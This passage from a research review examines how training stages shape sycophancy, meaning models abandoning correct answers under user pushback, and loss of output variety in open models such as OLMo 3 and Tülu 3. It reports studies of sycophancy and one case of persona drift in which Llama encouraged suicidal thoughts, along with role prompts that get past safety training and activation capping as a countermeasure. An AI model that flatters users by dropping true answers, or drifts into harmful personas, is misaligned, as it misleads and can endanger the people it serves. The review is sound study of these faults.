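The formula covers only the kinds of request in the training data, where users almost never object. Blank and colleagues assume that the student also picks up the difference in how the two teachers handle objections. They test this with a simple rule that uses $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ to predict how often the student gives in to objections, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers give in. For the original pair, the log-ratio is $\ln(13.6/0.6)=3.1$.

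The team trained 15 more students on answers from other pairs of teachers, always from the same model family. The log-ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$). The table shows four pairs of teachers in both orders, with each teacher's own rate in brackets the first time that teacher appears. The starting checkpoint's rate was 12.5 per cent.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Log-ratio | Student's rate (%) |
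|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | −3.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 24.5 |

Reversing the original labels almost eliminated the behaviour, reducing it to 0.6 per cent, but also damaged the model. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.3 to 39.3 per cent, partly because 21 per cent of its replies reached the length limit without a readable answer. Unreadable replies don't directly explain the 0.6 per cent, since nearly all the model's replies to the objections were readable. Still, a model that has learned to write like a very weak one may have changed in many ways.

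The last two rows contradict the rule. In most of the pairs, the teacher that gives way more is also the larger one, so the results also fit a simpler rule, that a student gives way more if it learns to prefer the larger model's answers. The two rules predict different results for only two pairs of teachers. With the OLMo 2 models, the student followed the teacher that gave way more, but with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B it followed the larger one, and by a wider margin. Some other difference between strong and weak models may therefore contribute to the effect.

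Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) also raised the rate, to between 32.4 and 44.5 per cent. The 44.5 per cent figure is doubtful because that model, trained with one version of APO, gave no readable answer to about half the objections. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate only to 21.3 per cent, which suggests that much of the increase under the other methods comes from the contrast with the rejected answers.

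### Searching for the responsible pairs

Blank and colleagues found no flattering examples that a developer could delete to prevent the rise. Only 4 per cent of the pairs came from conversations with more than one exchange, and among those they found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the preferred one was simply better written.

Under the amplification theory, preferred answers should agree with users more often than rejected ones. A judge model found agreement in 5.93 per cent of preferred answers and 6.41 per cent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer in 10.6 per cent of cases. Although these pairs rewarded correcting the user, the model trained on them became quicker to abandon correct answers.

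Automated filtering also failed. The team measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity in the test conversations, then looked for training pairs whose two answers differed in a similar way. Removing up to 60,000 of the closest matches did not reduce the behaviour. In the work that introduced this method, removing 30,000 pairs had reduced a different fault by 63 per cent.

Selecting the delta-learning pairs that seemed most likely to encourage giving way had little more effect than selecting pairs at random. The number of pairs mattered more. Students trained on random samples gave way 14.3 per cent of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27.3 per cent after 50,000 and 31.1 per cent after 75,000. The last rate is close to the released DPO model's, so a developer could discard over 70 per cent of the data without reducing the problem much. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teacher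 models that give way about equally often, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

### High scores before preference tuning

Yang and colleagues used three tests to follow OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 from base model to release. In SycEval, the model answers questions about mathematics and medicine and is then given arguments for a wrong answer. The test measures how often it switches from right to wrong. In the opinion test, which Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, the model reads a description of a person's background and views, then answers a question related to those views. The score is the percentage of answers that match the person's views, so 50 is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy.

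| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
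| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four were OLMo 3's.

SFT checkpoints score at least 92 per cent as high as their preference-tuned successors, but this figure somewhat understates the effect of preference tuning, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50 on the opinion test. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint reached 92 per cent of the preference-tuned model's score, but only 83 per cent of its margin above 50.

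The ELEPHANT average also leaves out two measures on which DPO had a larger effect, so it understates how much DPO changed the form of the sycophancy. Both measures use posts by Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, DPO raised the share of answers that avoided clear advice from 65.8 to 83.9 per cent in OLMo 3 and from 67.2 to 82.8 per cent in Tülu 3. It also lowered the share of OLMo 3's answers that accepted the user's framing of the situation from 87.7 to 70.5 per cent.

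OLMo 3's largest late rise in opinion score, from 81.8 to 93.5, came during RLVR, after preference tuning had ended. Neither paper explains the rise.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Strengthening this pattern could make a model more sycophantic, though only slightly in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly samples of training text produced the pattern. Examples from SFT and preference data scored roughly alike, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

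This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The top datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of math problems about people such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson, so the pattern may partly reflect a friendly tone or named characters. Counting examples is also of little use for judging preference tuning, which trains a model on the difference between two answers. Preferred answers did score slightly higher than rejected ones in all three families.

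Another difficulty in blaming SFT is that preference-tuned commercial models wrote many of the answers in these SFT datasets. Some of the sycophancy that a model learns during SFT may therefore come from another model's preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and can't rule it out, because the commercial models' training recipes are secret.

### Why both results can be right

The two teams' overall results agree for the two models they both tested. DPO made OLMo 3 give in to users more often and Tülu 3 less often. The size of the change depends on what the user says and what the question is about.

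| Kind of pushback and question | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no answer, MMLU (Blank) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Names a wrong answer, MMLU (Blank) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Names a wrong answer, mathematics (Yang) | 46.9 | 53.5 | 27.6 | 23.0 |
| Names a wrong answer, medicine (Yang) | 86.7 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 69.9 |

Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and three of the four types also add a claim of expertise, an invented justification or an invented citation. In a separate test from their main one, Blank and colleagues tried six objections that name a wrong option. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint already gave in to these 97.5 per cent of the time, which left little room for DPO to increase that rate.

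Blank and colleagues don't think this affects their conclusions, because the models ranked in mostly the same order whichever objections the team used. But it narrows those conclusions, since the rise they set out to explain disappears when the user names an answer. They also retrained Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with delta-learning answers to Tülu's own prompts. The rate rose from 11.4 to 27.0 per cent when objections named no answer, and fell from 71.4 to 59.7 per cent when they named one.

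SmolLM3 may be another example. One of its preference datasets, judging by the dataset's name, pairs responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, yet SmolLM3's SycEval score fell during preference tuning. SycEval may not have detected a rise in sycophancy because it always names an answer. The pairs also came from the data for SmolLM3's reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues had switched off.

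The questions also differed. Blank and colleagues needed 1,000 that all 49 models could answer, so they had to choose from the easiest 7.3 per cent of MMLU's test questions. Models probably have higher confidence in such answers, which would help to explain the low starting rate of 12.5 per cent and leave more room for an increase.

Blank and colleagues moved the rate from under 1 to 38 per cent by changing which models wrote the answers, with the same starting checkpoint and the same prompts. A developer who reads only Yang and colleagues might conclude that the choice of preference pairs hardly matters.

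### Deferring to a claim and giving way under pressure

SycEval also mixes two situations. Half of its rebuttals come after the model's answer, and half come before the question, as a note that gives the wrong answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested the two situations separately on 13 checkpoints from five lineages and concluded that models learn to agree with users in each situation at a different stage.

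They began by separating how far a claim moves a model from how sure the model was beforehand. Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the answer that the user suggests. Then

$$\text{push}=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}-\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $p_0$ is a probability without the suggestion and $p_s$ the probability with it. The first term is the model's lead, and the model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large.

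Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the answer a user will suggest 30 per cent. Its own answer leads by $\log 2=0.69$ in log probability. A tuned model gives the two answers 95 and 1 per cent, a lead of 4.55. A suggestion that reduces both leads by the same amount, 2, changes only the base model's answer.

In the models Yao and colleagues tested, training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. On a test that counts changed answers, a tuned model can therefore look less sycophantic just because it is more confident. This may be why all three SycEval scores dropped from the base model to the SFT model.

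Every base model shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training almost always preserved the order of influence among such sources. On ten chosen comparisons between sources, across five lineages and four datasets, the base model and the released model trained from it agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the shift came from merely mentioning an option, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B.

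The results were different in conversation, where base models mostly kept their answers after the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every tuned model dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when Yao and colleagues compared answers given with equal confidence. This behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the rate was highest after SFT and DPO lowered it, as in the other two papers, but in OLMo 2 it rose at every stage.

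Suggesting a specific answer had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", most of the tuned models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence would abandon its high-confidence answers least often. Qwen2.5 Instruct showed that pattern, so a company can train a chatbot without making it fully compliant.

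The finding about base models comes from three models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with three to four billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge.

### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large base models, which had no RLHF, already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. This was surprising because base models are trained only to continue text, not to please users. The researchers suggested that the models had picked it up from websites where people with similar views talk to each other.

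In 2023, an independent blogger ran one of the same tests, on opinions about language research, on OpenAI's base models. The models agreed with the user between 52 and 57 per cent of the time, close to the neutral 50. Only some of OpenAI's later, tuned models agreed strongly. The blogger also tried wording closer to the original prompt and the original way of counting, but neither made much difference.

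Yang and colleagues' base models are closer to the 2022 result. On the same questions about language research, they agreed with the user 67 to 78 per cent of the time. Size can't explain this, because these models have only three to eight billion weights and OpenAI's largest base models were much bigger. Nobody has established why, but there are several possible explanations.

Base models may learn to agree with users partly because developers now put instructions and sample conversations into their training data. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides some support. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then compared how often the model abandoned it after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark. At the end of the main pretraining stage, OLMo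 3 7B abandoned the verdict 24 percentage points more often after disagreement than after the neutral remark. Mid-training then introduced instruction data, and within 2,000 steps the difference was 59 points.

That jump can't be the whole explanation. Agreement with an opinion the user gave in a single message, which is closer to the opinion test, stayed about the same over those steps. Another open model, Apertus v1 8B, also had instruction-style text in its pretraining data but didn't give way much until SFT.

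The change in method could also matter. The earlier tests compared the probabilities of two lettered options. Yang and colleagues let the model write freely, had a judge decide which side it took, and discarded answers with no clear position. If a base model takes a clear position mostly when it repeats the user's, discarding its other answers raises its score.

A third possibility is that the base model is answering as the user rather than as an assistant. A question in Yang and colleagues' version opens with someone called Mark giving his views, asks whether "you" agree with a claim, and ends with "Answer:". A base model could continue this as Mark's own reply to a survey. Its answer would then match Mark's views, and the test would count that as sycophancy. In the blogger's version, a character labelled as the assistant gave the answer.

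Huang and Cai's wider results suggest that no single stage is always responsible. Most of their lineages gave way to some extent before any SFT or preference tuning, and later training raised or lowered the amount by a median of 11 points. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly held firm. But Huang and Cai made each model defend a verdict it hadn't chosen, which may be easier to abandon than its own answer to a factual question.

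### What follows for hobbyist models

None of these experiments used a typical hobbyist model, so what follows is inference.

Many hobbyists start from a company's instruct model. Probably most do, though nobody has counted. Such a model has already learned to give in to users. If a hobbyist's version also gives in when a user objects, the hobbyist's preference data may have had little to do with it. The same applies to a model like NeuralHermes, whose parent was trained only with SFT, because GPT-4 wrote much of the SFT data.

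In such a comparison, another model from the same base isn't a good substitute for a model's own earlier checkpoint. Huang and Cai tested Hermes 3, from Teknium and colleagues, against Meta's own instruct model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. One question was about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, Hermes 3's probability of abandoning it rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while that of Meta's model rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Across all the questions, a model's own preference-tuned checkpoint predicted which verdicts the final model would abandon far better than another model from the same base did.

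Many hobbyists also train on pairs in which a strong model wrote the preferred answer and a weak model wrote the rejected one. Blank and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a model give in to users more often, but the direction of the effect depends on the teachers. In Intel's dataset, for example, Llama 2 wrote the rejected answers. If it gives in more often than the OpenAI models that wrote the preferred ones, the log-ratio is negative and training on the pairs should make a model give in less often. The OLMo 2 teachers show that the weaker model can give in more often than the stronger one.

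The number of pairs may also matter. NeuralHermes trained on 3,200 pairs, while 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised OLMo 3's rate by less than two points. The learning rates and methods differed too much to apply that figure to NeuralHermes, but it is a reason not to expect a large effect from a short run.

A direct, inexpensive test would be to ask OpenHermes-2.5 and NeuralHermes the same questions, object to their right answers with and without naming an alternative, and compare how often each model abandons a right answer. Running the same test on the two teachers would show whether the log-ratio favors keeping a right answer or abandoning it. To find out whether the teachers caused any difference between the models, the tester could then repeat Labonne's one-hour training run twice, once with the labels reversed and once with answers from two models that abandon right answers equally often.

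## Loss of variety and of character

Long-term users of preference-tuned models often complain that the models have become dull. This complaint is sometimes called "persona collapse", a term that covers three different faults. A model may give almost the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Models from different makers may come to sound alike. A model playing a pirate or a murderer may go back to sounding like a helpful assistant. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own measure.

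### Counting a model's different answers

A LessWrong post, *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, gives a simple case of repetition. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 chose Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time. One way to put a number on this is the effective number of answers,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. A model that chose all five weekdays equally often would have an effective number of 5. If the other four days share the remaining 20 per cent equally, Qwen3's is $e^{0.78}=2.2$, little more variety than a coin toss between two days.

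Asking for an even spread of answers doesn't help much. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls when prompted to give all options equally often. On some prompts the top option led by more than 14 units of log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes output more random, from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to one.

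Counting distinct answers doesn't work for stories, because two stories are rarely identical word for word. Researchers instead use a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar meanings get similar numbers. They compute the similarity of every pair of answers, usually between 0 and 1, and subtract the average from 1 to get a diversity score. The Vendi score combines counting with similarity. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if they all mean the same thing to 16 if none resemble each other.

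### How tuning narrows the choice

The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so two jokes with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model could maximize its reward by giving its highest-scoring answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

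Raters make this worse if they give familiar text a higher score than equally good but unusual text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality, $r=r_{\text{true}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the starting model's own probability serves as the measure of how typical an answer is. Putting this into the best solution gives

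$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When answers are equally good, tuning raises each one's starting probability to the power $\gamma$, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. The table shows this for four equally good jokes, using an invented $\alpha$ of 0.5.

| | Starting model | β = 0.5 (γ = 2) | β = 0.1 (γ = 6) |
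|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| Joke B | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Joke C | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Joke D | 10% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Effective number of jokes | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

To check that raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset, in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. The direction of the effect is clear, but these values can't be used in the formula, because the team measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Clarity may also explain some of the effect, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the clearer one may be more predictable.

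*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings won't remove a preference that most raters share. Raters also can't see when a model repeats itself across conversations. Someone comparing two jokes about coffee, for example, doesn't know that the model tells the winning one to almost everyone who asks.

### What each training stage removes

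The early controlled evidence comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of Meta's first LLaMA model, with seven billion weights, on summaries and general instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logic. RLHF made the answers to a single prompt much less varied than SFT did. Across different prompts, the loss was smaller and appeared on only some measures, which suggests that the model gave somewhat similar answers whatever the request. But the RLHF versions handled unfamiliar kinds of input better.

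Kirk and colleagues measured from the SFT model onwards, which leaves out any variety that SFT had already removed, and SFT can remove a lot. Zhang and colleagues had the model from each stage of Tülu 3 70B's training continue poems, and the diversity score roughly halved at each step, from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the output diversity of three versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero is trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage of the base model's diversity of meaning that remained after each training stage.

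| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct but by only 4 in Think, which had little left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its SFT data, which came from just two teacher models. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint but used data from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Further tuning can therefore also increase a model's diversity.

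Results differ in other model lineages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some models produce more varied output than the text they should match.

Some of the variety lost in tuning is not worth keeping, because a base model's answers vary partly because it makes different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

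The trade-off is harder to judge in fiction. The Vendi score for 16 stories from one prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The judge, like a human rater, compared one pair at a time, so it could not assess variety across the whole set. Think's score for variety of wording on the same task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a test of wording alone would have shown an improvement.

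### Different makers, similar answers

Convergence between models is measured by how similar their answers to the same prompt are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, using more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine-word answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Answers from a single model were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.

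Some of this similarity is expected, because answers to one prompt share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures only with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which hardly resemble each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The lower end of the range between models is therefore about what different ideas would produce. However, ordinary same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs, so some of the effect remains.

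The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. According to Jiang and colleagues, metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and had another model label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but much of that came from answers that offered several. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9.

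This correction changes the description of the result more than it reduces the concern about lost variety, since four in five answers used the same image. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team asked people for metaphors, and most people may also compare time to a river.

Neither team compared each model with its own earlier checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble one another because they share data or were trained on other models' output. Both explanations apply to community models, many of which were trained on GPT-4's answers or ratings. Preference tuning could increase the resemblance without having caused it in the first place.

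### Stock phrases

Users noticed the sameness before anyone measured it. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the common observation that ChatGPT seemed to repeat the same handful of jokes. Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, describes a recognizable "ChatGPTese" and models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. Users came to call the overused words and phrases "slop".

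EQ-Bench, a set of tests of emotional intelligence and writing, includes a slop score based on lists of overused words. *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) cites EQ-Bench's figures on "delves", whose use rose 25-fold after 2023. That increase measures a change in writing over time, not any one model's use of the word.

Samuel Paech, the independent developer behind EQ-Bench, has since measured individual models. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative prompts and divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human writing:

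$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

In the output of Google's gemma-3-12b, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common in some models as in human text. A ratio can be huge because people rarely use a word, even if the model doesn't repeat it constantly. If people wrote "Elara" once in a billion words, the model would write it about once in 12,000 words of fiction. The "It's not X, it's Y" pattern may annoy readers more, though its ratio is far smaller.

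Overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families. Some of what readers recognize as a single machine voice is therefore specific to one family, and it can even come from identifiable documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data from its later training.

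A slop ratio compares a model with people, so it can't show at which stage of training the model learned the phrases. In an experiment more informative about preference tuning, Paech and colleagues tried to train the phrases out of gemma-3-12b, using preference pairs built at the point where a banned phrase began. The rejected token might start "Elara", while the preferred ones started other names. DPO on these pairs cut the phrases by 80 to 82 per cent, but writing quality fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100 and vocabulary became less varied. The team's own method raises the scores of several alternatives at once and keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. It cut the phrases by 83 to 92 per cent and left quality within 1 per cent of the original.

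DPO reduced variety even when the preference pairs favoured unusual words. This result comes from one set of pairs and a beta of 0.1. The contrast with the other method suggests that the loss function caused the reduction, rather than preference data in itself.

### What fiction users reported

Hobbyists who write stories or play characters with models have long worked around these faults. Paech and colleagues describe two tools from 2024 that change how a program picks tokens. XTC skips the most likely tokens when several are plausible, and DRY blocks phrases that have already appeared in the conversation. Other hobbyists looked for better models, including merges of existing ones.

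A user in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* found chat-tuned versions of Mistral-7B poor at stories and humour, and merges such as go-bruins more balanced. The user thought this was because the makers of earlier favourites, including Zephyr, OpenHermes and Starling, had concentrated too much on SFT, DPO and RLHF.

The models don't fit neatly into the explanation's categories. OpenHermes had no preference tuning, and go-bruins, one of the contaminated merges, descends from LeoScorpius, a model trained with DPO. Merging may have diluted each parent's quirks by averaging them, which would make a model more balanced without undoing any preference tuning.

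Few of these reports compare a model with its parent. The user compared merges with their parents on logic and code, and found Marcoroni worse than its parent in private tests, but did not do so for stories or humour. Role-players who complain of kind-hearted villains describe only the tuned model. The before-and-after evidence on variety comes from research teams that worked with released checkpoints or trained their own models.

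### Where the assistant sits

Detecting when a model slips out of a character and back into being an assistant requires a different test. The simplest is to have a judge model read each reply and label it as fully in character, partly in character while admitting to being an AI, or out of character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a project with Anthropic, used such labels to find a second measure inside the model.

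They told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked every role the same 240 questions. For each role they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The assistant axis is the difference:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r,\qquad \text{position}=\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

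Here $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the default assistant, $\bar h_r$ the average for role $r$, and $h$ the activations during the reply under test. A high position means the model is close to its default character. The axis closely matched the largest source of variation among the roles, which ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other in all three models.

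Shifting the activations along $v$, in either direction, changes the model's character. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. After Lu and colleagues shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. A larger shift produced mystical, theatrical prose, so moving further from the assistant end doesn't necessarily make the model better at playing a role.

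In longer conversations, the user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits and technical help kept models near the assistant persona, while emotional confessions and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues were studying drift away from the assistant persona, and role-players complain of the opposite. But if the same pattern holds in a story, a player who pauses to ask for an edit may move the model back toward that persona.

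### When the characters form

The axis probably begins to form in pretraining. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models more often completed "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. Later training seems to have built the assistant from helpful human characters that the base model could already imitate.

Researchers can study the timing more closely with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Anthropic in 2025. To make one, they prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, average the activations over each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) did this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining.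 They still differed a good deal from the final ones, but they could already steer the finished Instruct model. Yang and colleagues summarize the work as showing that the vectors are stable by early mid-training, though most of the change came well before that.

During OLMo 3's pretraining, the evil vector reached full strength very early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. If a model tells poor jokes, preference tuning may not be the cause.

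Preference tuning affects how readily a character appears. SFT weakened only the impoliteness vector's effect, while the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell at the DPO stage. If DPO made villains harder to bring out, that would fit the role-players' experience. But the team measured how much steering raised a trait above its normal level, and a trait that is already strong has less room to rise. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave in to rebuttals somewhat more often after DPO, so the sycophancy vector's weaker effect doesn't mean the model became less sycophantic.

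Pretraining supplies the characters and the material for the assistant. SFT makes the assistant the default and can remove much of the variety. Preference tuning then adjusts both the assistant and the variety, by amounts that depend on the data and on what earlier stages left. A bland voice in a hobbyist's model could therefore come from any of the models it was built from, and the preference stage is not necessarily the cause.

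### When a steady voice is wanted, and how variety returns

Many users want the assistant to hold its character. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama drifted away from the assistant while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min\big(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0\big)$$

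If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction to a reply at 3 and leaves a reply at 6 unchanged. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used a role to get round safety training, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. It would presumably also make the model worse at playing villains.

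Some training methods preserve variety. *PRISM* (2026), for example, keeps a model's attempts at mathematics and code varied during reinforcement learning. Prompting can restore some of the lost variety without further training. Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling asks for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer. On the Tülu 3 poems, it brought diversity after DPO back to about two-thirds of the base model's level, compared with 24 per cent for an ordinary request. People who compared pairs of jokes rated their variety 3.01 out of 4, up from 1.83 with an ordinary request.

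Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, since a plain request for a list scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain list on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, the list covered 93 per cent of the right ones and verbalized sampling covered 87 per cent. For poems and stories, though, Zhang and colleagues' raters found more variety with verbalized sampling than with a list. Either way, much of the variety that seems lost is still in the weights, and a test that asks for one answer at a time will miss it.

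## What can be inferred from models trained without controls

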